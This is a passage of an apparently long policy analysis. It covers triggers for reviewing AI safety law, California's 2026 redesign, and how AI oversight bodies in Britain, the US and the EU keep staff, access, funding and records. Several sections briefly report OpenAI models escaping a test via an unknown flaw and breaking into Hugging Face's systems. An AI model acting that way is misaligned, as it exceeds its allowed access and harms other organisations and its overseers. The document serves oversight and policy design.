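| Capable models outside the law | Three or more of the ten most capable models | Review of the definition within three months |
| Serious incidents | A model breaks into another organisation's systems and nobody had a duty to report it | Temporary reporting duty and review of the definition of an incident |
| Rate of progress | Progress on any one of several measures speeds up by half or more | One-month check of thresholds and deadlines |
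| Timing of duties | A company uses a model in-house for 60 days before its first safety duty falls due | Review of when duties begin |

The incident trigger names a specific event because officials and companies could argue for months about whether an incident was "serious". The Hugging Face break-in would have met this trigger.

The timing trigger applies when a duty takes effect only after the risk has begun. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March, lets 2,000 of its engineers use it the next day and releases it on 1 September. A safety report due on release would come six months after the model started writing the company's code, perhaps including code for training its successor. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's recent data include an internal model that predicts text better than GPT-6.2.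 Regulators cannot see when staff start using such a model, so the law would have to make companies report the date.

### The quarterly coverage test

Suppose an audit office lists the ten most capable models every quarter and must review the law if three or more fall outside it. If the definition works well, each model might have a 5% chance of falling outside. If the models are independent of one another, the chance of a false alarm is one minus the chances of zero, one and two misses:

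1 − 0.95¹⁰ − (10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹) − (45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸) ≈ 1.2%

If the definition has become so poor that each model has a 40% chance of falling outside, the same calculation gives:

1 − 0.6¹⁰ − (10 × 0.4 × 0.6⁹) − (45 × 0.4² × 0.6⁸) ≈ 83%

The audit office would therefore usually notice a bad definition in the first quarter and seldom review a good one. Requiring a different number of models would change the balance:

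| Models outside the law needed for a review | False alarms per quarter | Detection per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 8.6% | 95% |
| Three | 1.2% | 83% |
| Four | 0.1% | 62% |

But the models are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one company makes four of the ten and trains them the same way, so the law covers either all four or none. If the other six remain independent, the false alarm rate rises to 5.2% and detection falls to 67%. Rival companies also copy one another's methods, which would make the misses more correlated. Results from successive quarters are correlated too, because many of the same models will still be on the list.

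Some of these false alarms would be useful, though. If the law missed four of the ten best models because one company had changed its methods, legislators would probably want to know, even if the definition still worked for every other company.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for the test. Suppose the office knows that two of the ten models are outside a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and five are covered, but has no compute figures for the other three. The number outside could be between two and five, so the office cannot tell whether the trigger has been met. Third-party estimates may be too imprecise to settle it. If an estimate of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 2.4 × 10²⁶, on either side of the threshold.

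The office could count a model as uncovered if its training compute is unknown, which would give companies that want to avoid a review a reason to disclose it. Requiring every company with a model on the list to report the model's training compute to the office in confidence would be more reliable. This duty would have to apply to companies that the rest of the law doesn't cover, because the test is meant to find them.

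The test would still miss a model that is dangerous in only one field, such as biology, and any model a company does not release.

### A sudden change in the rate of progress

Pachocki proposes pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, as the measure. It shows how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a quarter would have a loss of 1.39.

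OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same text from its own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and a colleague, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

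This would easily meet the trigger, but other measures give different results. *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a blog, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that time came from later training and longer reasoning. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

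A trigger based only on loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that progress on Epoch's capabilities index accelerated by 90% that April. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, accelerated by 40% in October. A rule that required two measures to accelerate by at least 50% would also have missed the change, because only Epoch's index accelerated that much.

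Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss changed course in 2026 but two capability indices did not. METR tentatively explains the gap by differences in how well models use longer answers. Capability measures can also diverge from each other. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures. The exception gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

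The speed-up may also be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and spare computing power all at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, describes a similar pattern in Epoch's index, where OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but each company sped up only once. Toby Ord has suggested that the change in OpenAI's loss could be a measurement error, and OpenAI admits that its sample of test text was small.

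These doubts are good reasons not to change the rules automatically when the trend changes, but weaker reasons not to check what happened. Even a one-off jump can leave a threshold out of date, and little is lost by spending a month on a check if the jump turns out to be an error. The trigger therefore requires only one measure to speed up.

The loss figures are also hard to compare between companies, because each splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 500. If one company splits the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5. A regulator could avoid this problem by comparing each company's models only with that company's earlier ones, as long as the company kept its tokenization method and test text the same.

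METR dated the change to February 2026 but published its analysis on 24 November, two days after OpenAI released the data. The delay of about nine months came almost entirely from secrecy. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position. Other companies may hesitate to publish theirs for the same reason, although Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. If the largest developers had been required to send their figures to a regulator in confidence every quarter, officials could have started asking questions by the summer.

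### California's redesign

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety rules after several incidents in which models behaved in ways their developers did not intend. The order revived parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch" for dangerous models (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

Newsom also convened four experts: professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer. Agencies also had to speed up work on two new laws. One was SB 813, the bill on private verifiers, which Newsom had signed by then. The other, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

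California's Government Operations Agency consulted the experts and the state's emergency office, and published its report on 18 November, two months after the order. The Governor of California summarised the main proposals:

- the state, instead of the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI companies;
- independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment;
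- companies would have to report more types of safety incident and have verified plans for containing and shutting down their models;
- the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- the state could cap recursive self-improvement (AI designing its own successor).

Several of these ideas had been proposed before, so the incidents seem to have made old proposals politically possible more than they produced new ones. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to have outside auditors check their safety measures. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns.

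The report's approach to scope is very different from SB 53's. Its baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies", and none of the proposals in the governor's summary mentions a compute threshold. A developer could not avoid the standards by training an efficient model, and testing during training would address the problem of duties that take effect too late. But legislators would still have to decide what counts as an AI company, including whether a shop that adapts another company's chatbot is one, and which models are dangerous enough for the state to shut down.

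The proposals are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

### What a trigger fixed in advance would have changed

An incident trigger would probably not have given California a new law any sooner. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, so a trigger might have started the review a month or two before Newsom did. But in election years the Legislature's regular session ends on 31 August, which would have left very little time to finish a review and pass a bill.

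The coverage test could have saved more time. If SB 53 had included it from the start, with confidential compute figures, officials might have learned during 2026 that most of that year's Claude models were below the threshold, rather than waiting for an Anthropic co-founder to mention it in December. We do not know how many of these models would have been among the top ten each quarter. If three had been in the top ten in April, a three-month review would have ended in July, a few weeks before the legislative session ended.

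Either trigger would have made the redesign less dependent on the governor. No law required Newsom to issue the order, and a governor with other priorities could have waited for the department's annual report, which does not have to address the definition of an incident. The incident trigger would also have required a public explanation of why nobody had to report the break-in. In his summary, the governor proposes wider reporting but does not say which part of the old definition failed.

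The review might have been more independent too. Newsom chose the expert group, and one of his agencies wrote the report. McCray and colleagues found that in all five of their examples, regulators kept the people who assess the evidence separate from those who decide whether to change the rule. In California, an audit office that answered to the Legislature could have done the assessment.

### Gaming and convenient triggers

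Companies could try to avoid a trigger. If the audit office always lists the top ten models on the last day of the quarter, a company can release its new model a day later. To prevent this, the office could choose the date at random and announce it afterwards. A company could also keep its best model in-house, which is one reason to have a timing trigger as well.

Companies have much more reason to avoid a trigger that halts their work than one that only starts a review. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica summarises Anthropic's worry that a limit on loss would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. If the trigger only started a review, a developer that changed its methods to keep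 its loss figures steady would gain only a delay in the review of the law.

Having several triggers increases the number of false alarms. If each of the four triggers had a 1.2% chance of a false alarm each quarter and they were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in any year would be about 17%. An oversight body could cope with one unnecessary review every five or six years. With twenty triggers it would face about one a year, and officials might stop taking them seriously.

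Vague triggers let officials choose when to act. California's *Government Code section 11549.65* directs the Department of Technology to update a report on generative AI "as needed, to respond to significant developments". Officials could justify an update in almost any week, or decline to make one by saying that no development was significant enough. A precise trigger is harder to ignore, especially if the law lets people sue when a review does not start, as they did over the EPA's late reviews.

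Legislators can also build a political preference into the triggers. All four triggers in the table are based on signs that the law covers too little or acts too late, so companies could fairly complain that reviews would only add duties. Another trigger could start a review if the law seems to cover too much, for example if testers examined 20 randomly chosen covered models and found no serious danger in 15.

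## What should an AI oversight body keep when its remit changes?

A review may produce better rules, but they will achieve little if the oversight body loses its specialists or its access to companies during the change. Four assets are useful under almost any technical paradigm: technical staff, a legal right to information, stable funding, and records together with the working relationships behind them. Governments have already changed the missions of some AI bodies they set up in 2023 and 2024, and these cases give some early evidence of how such assets are lost.

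### Three AI bodies

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute describes itself as a directorate of the science and technology department. It has no statute of its own, so ministers could reorganise or close it without asking Parliament. It tests models and studies safeguards, but it cannot order a company to hand over a model. It relies on agreements, including a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

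The American body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It also depends on companies' cooperation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

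Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to use the European Commission's powers under the AI Act to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. It can also restrict access to a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the unit that evaluates models has only 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

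| | Britain | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry | Part of a Commerce Department agency | Part of the Commission, with powers from the AI Act |
| Power over companies | None; works by agreement | None; works by agreement | Can demand information, test models, restrict them and impose fines |
| Size | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | 36 people in the evaluation unit |
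| Changes of name | One | Two | None |

If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the American centre could afford 40 people with nothing left for computing, and the British institute could afford 320. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the British institute's testing, research and work on technical standards.

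### Changes caused by politics

When a new technology changes an oversight body, it usually changes the body's tests and hiring. Political changes more often affect its name, its leaders or who controls its results.

Most of the recent changes at the American centre were political. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre's latest name uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

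Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News reported that officials had recently asked the centre to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had been asking why since August. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

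Britain renamed its AI institute for both political and technical reasons. In 2025 ministers narrowed its mission to national security and crime, and said it would not work on bias or free speech. That was a political choice, but models were also getting better at hacking and biology, so some shift towards security would have made sense under any government. In September 2026 the institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A post like this gives the institute more influence over policy, but may make it harder for its staff to criticise the government.

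*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes an institute in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Companies may be less willing to share models with a body that might soon regulate them.

### From chatbots to agents

Technology has changed the work of all three bodies. In 2023 evaluators could learn a lot about a chatbot by asking it questions. They might give it 500 chemistry problems and have experts mark the answers. Testing an agent's hacking skills takes much more preparation. Evaluators have to build a copy of a company's network, give the agent tools and a goal, and record what it does for several hours.

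Testing agents can also be dangerous. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped their test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. An oversight body that tests agents therefore needs people who can contain them, as well as people who can grade chemistry answers.

Models that a company uses only in-house are harder to examine, because outsiders cannot open an account and try them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have secure access to a model's internal workings, its training process, the company's decisions about computing, and its staff. They describe four levels of assurance, with auditors depending more on what the company tells them at the lower levels. Auditors working at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, but that level is not yet feasible.

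They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, an auditor might conclude that an office agent is safe as long as it cannot send email. If the company connected the agent to email a week later, the finding would no longer apply.

The AI Act should make this shift easier in Europe. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address cybersecurity risks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. An agent can pose any of these dangers, so the Office can start testing agents without a new mission.

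### How to protect the four assets

Experienced staff can apply much of what they know to a new kind of model. Someone who has tested chatbots knows that a model can score well because it saw the questions in training, and the same problem affects tests of agents. But a small team can quickly lose its expertise in an entire field. If a unit of 36 people has two biologists and a company hires both, the unit can no longer judge whether a model's advice on viruses is dangerous. Better pay and permanent posts would help, as would having at least three people in each important field. A director with a fixed term, whom ministers can remove only for stated reasons, would encourage staff to stay through a change of government.

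Access that depends on agreements is easy to lose. A company can delay a test or withdraw, and it has the most reason to do so when a new model looks dangerous. A legal right to information would prevent this if it covered every AI system a company develops or uses. If it covered only released models above a compute threshold, it would become outdated along with the threshold. The European powers are the strongest of the three, but the AI Act's duties mostly concern models that companies put on the market, so it is less certain how far they cover models used only in-house.

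A right to ask for information also has limits, because officials need to know what to ask about. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports a complaint by Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. According to GovAI, OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but perhaps only after the public announcement. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could alert it to problems that a company has not reported.

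Funding is vulnerable when politicians decide it every year. A budget set for several years or a levy on developers would help. If ten large developers each paid $2 million a year, the American centre's budget would triple. But the levy should not depend on training compute, because if companies switched to a method that needed less, the centre would lose income just when it had to learn a new way of testing.

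Records are easy to neglect because their value may not be clear for years. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Evaluators can interpret this trend only if they keep the old results and know which tools and time limits they used. A law could require the body to archive this information, publish results on a fixed schedule with dangerous details removed, and pass everything to any successor.

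Working relationships are harder to write into law, but an oversight body can keep them from depending on one person. For example, two of its officials could know each company's safety team and practise an emergency with them once a year. After the American chemical security programme lapsed, companies no longer knew whom to call.

### Do public bodies live forever?

In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the American federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, 421 in all. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15%, had disappeared. But his method missed agencies that opened and closed between those years, such as one that lasted from 1935 to 1945.

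Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this problem by following 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of that period, 251 of them had closed. The article gives this as 62%, but it is 59%. The agencies existed for 6,550 agency-years in total, so the average risk of closure was:

251 ÷ 6,550 ≈ 3.8% a year

At that rate, about a third of agencies would close within ten years. Lewis found that an agency created by statute was about half as likely to close as one created by executive action. The risk rose by about two-thirds under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created.

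The American AI centre has both risk factors, since it has no statute and the presidency changed parties about a year after it opened. It survived under new names, and Lewis does not count a change of name alone as a termination, but does count a change of name, location and functions together. So if the administration moved the whole centre to the White House and gave it different work, it would count as terminated even if it kept the same staff.

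Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, studied 63 bodies created during President Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. Those created by law had lasted 36.9 years on average, and those created by executive or departmental order 8.5. Only eight were created by order, though, and Roosevelt may have used orders for jobs meant to be short. Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress during 83% of the closures, so a body is not necessarily safe while the party that created it is in power.

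Adapting early may not protect an agency either. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, examined 142 independent federal agencies between 1933 and 2011, of which 52% had closed. Agencies with the smallest budgets faced about three times the risk of closure. Agencies that changed their stated mission a year before Congress changed the law faced more than seven times the risk, while those that changed it about two years after a new law faced a lower risk than usual.

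This does not prove that adapting early causes closure, since an agency already in trouble may rewrite its mission to save itself. Mission changes were also rare in the data, and the study measured mission statements, not daily work. An AI oversight body could probably start testing agents without much risk of closure if its legal mission already covered them.

All these studies are American, and Lewis excluded purely advisory bodies, so the figures are a poor guide to a committee like UKXIRA. They also measure survival rather than usefulness. The US Bureau of Mines, set up to make mining safer, lasted 22 years after the government created a rival agency in 1973 to inspect mine safety. Congress ended the bureau's funding in 1995, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months.

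### Easy to reshape, easy to weaken

An administrative office can change quickly. British ministers can create a team to test AI agents without waiting for a bill, but they could also close the team or tell it to keep its results private. A body with its own statute is better protected, but its legal duties can become outdated, as some of those given to the HFEA, the UK's fertility regulator, have.

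Most of this conflict comes from putting too much detail in the statute. If Parliament had passed a law in 2023 requiring the institute to "test language models before release", the institute might now need an amendment to examine an agent that a company uses in-house. A mission "to find out whether AI systems in development or use could seriously endanger the public" would cover both tasks. The statute could protect the four assets and let the director choose the tests, teams and specialists.

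The European arrangement is already close to this. Because the AI Act gives the enforcement powers to the Commission, reorganising the AI Office would not remove them. The Commission can also update the compute threshold. But the Act does not guarantee the evaluation unit a particular number of staff, so a future Commission could weaken the unit by not replacing people who leave.

In the United States, the House science committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to vote for the actual spending. Legal status alone would not stop an administration from leaving the director's job empty or withholding reports. To prevent that, the law would have to set publication dates and a time limit for appointing a director.

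Elected governments have a reasonable claim to set an oversight body's priorities. A minister may decide that hacking matters more than biased chatbots, and voters can judge that decision if the minister announces it. But ministers don't need the power to change or hide test results in order to set priorities, so a statute can forbid such interference while still letting them choose what the body works on.

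### Redesign, merger, dormancy or closure

When a technology changes, a government can choose between these four options by asking whether the danger remains, whether another body could deal with it, and whether there is enough work to keep specialists in practice. It should also ask how long it would take to rebuild the body.

| Situation | Best choice | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| The danger remains and there is plenty of work, but the technique has changed | Redesign | All four assets, with new tests |
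| Another body has the powers to do most of the same work | Merger | Staff, records and a separate budget line |
| There is little work now, but the danger could return | Dormancy | Legal powers, records and a condition for recall |
| The danger has gone, or ordinary law deals with it | Closure | Records, with a named successor to hold them |

A merger can preserve much more of an agency than a closure. In 1995, when Congress closed the Bureau of Mines, the government also ended the National Biological Service's independence. But most of the service's staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey, so the country kept their expertise. The larger agency may gradually give its new staff other work, so a separate budget line is useful.

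Dormancy suits an oversight body whose technology has stalled, since specialists soon leave when they have nothing to do. It would be a poor choice in a field where companies release new models every few months.

Redesign is the best choice for the American AI centre. The danger remains, as the Hugging Face break-in shows, and there are plenty of models to test. Intelligence agencies can study hacking and weapons, but they keep much of their work secret. The White House can coordinate policy but is not set up to run a testing laboratory. Rebuilding the centre later would be slow, given how long the EU took just to set up its scientific panel.

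The redesign should keep the centre in the Commerce Department and give it a statute, a director with a fixed term and a legal right to examine models that companies use in-house. The centre would also need a larger budget, because $10 million is very little for testing agents. One official based at the White House could deal with the coordination problems, so the centre's leaders would not have to move there. Congress should require the centre to publish its findings, with a short delay when a company needs time to fix a flaw.

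If Congress later created a regulator with the power to inspect AI companies, merging the centre into it would make more sense. Otherwise, the two bodies would compete for the same few specialists and ask companies for the same information. The centre's staff and test records could move to the regulator together before the centre closed.
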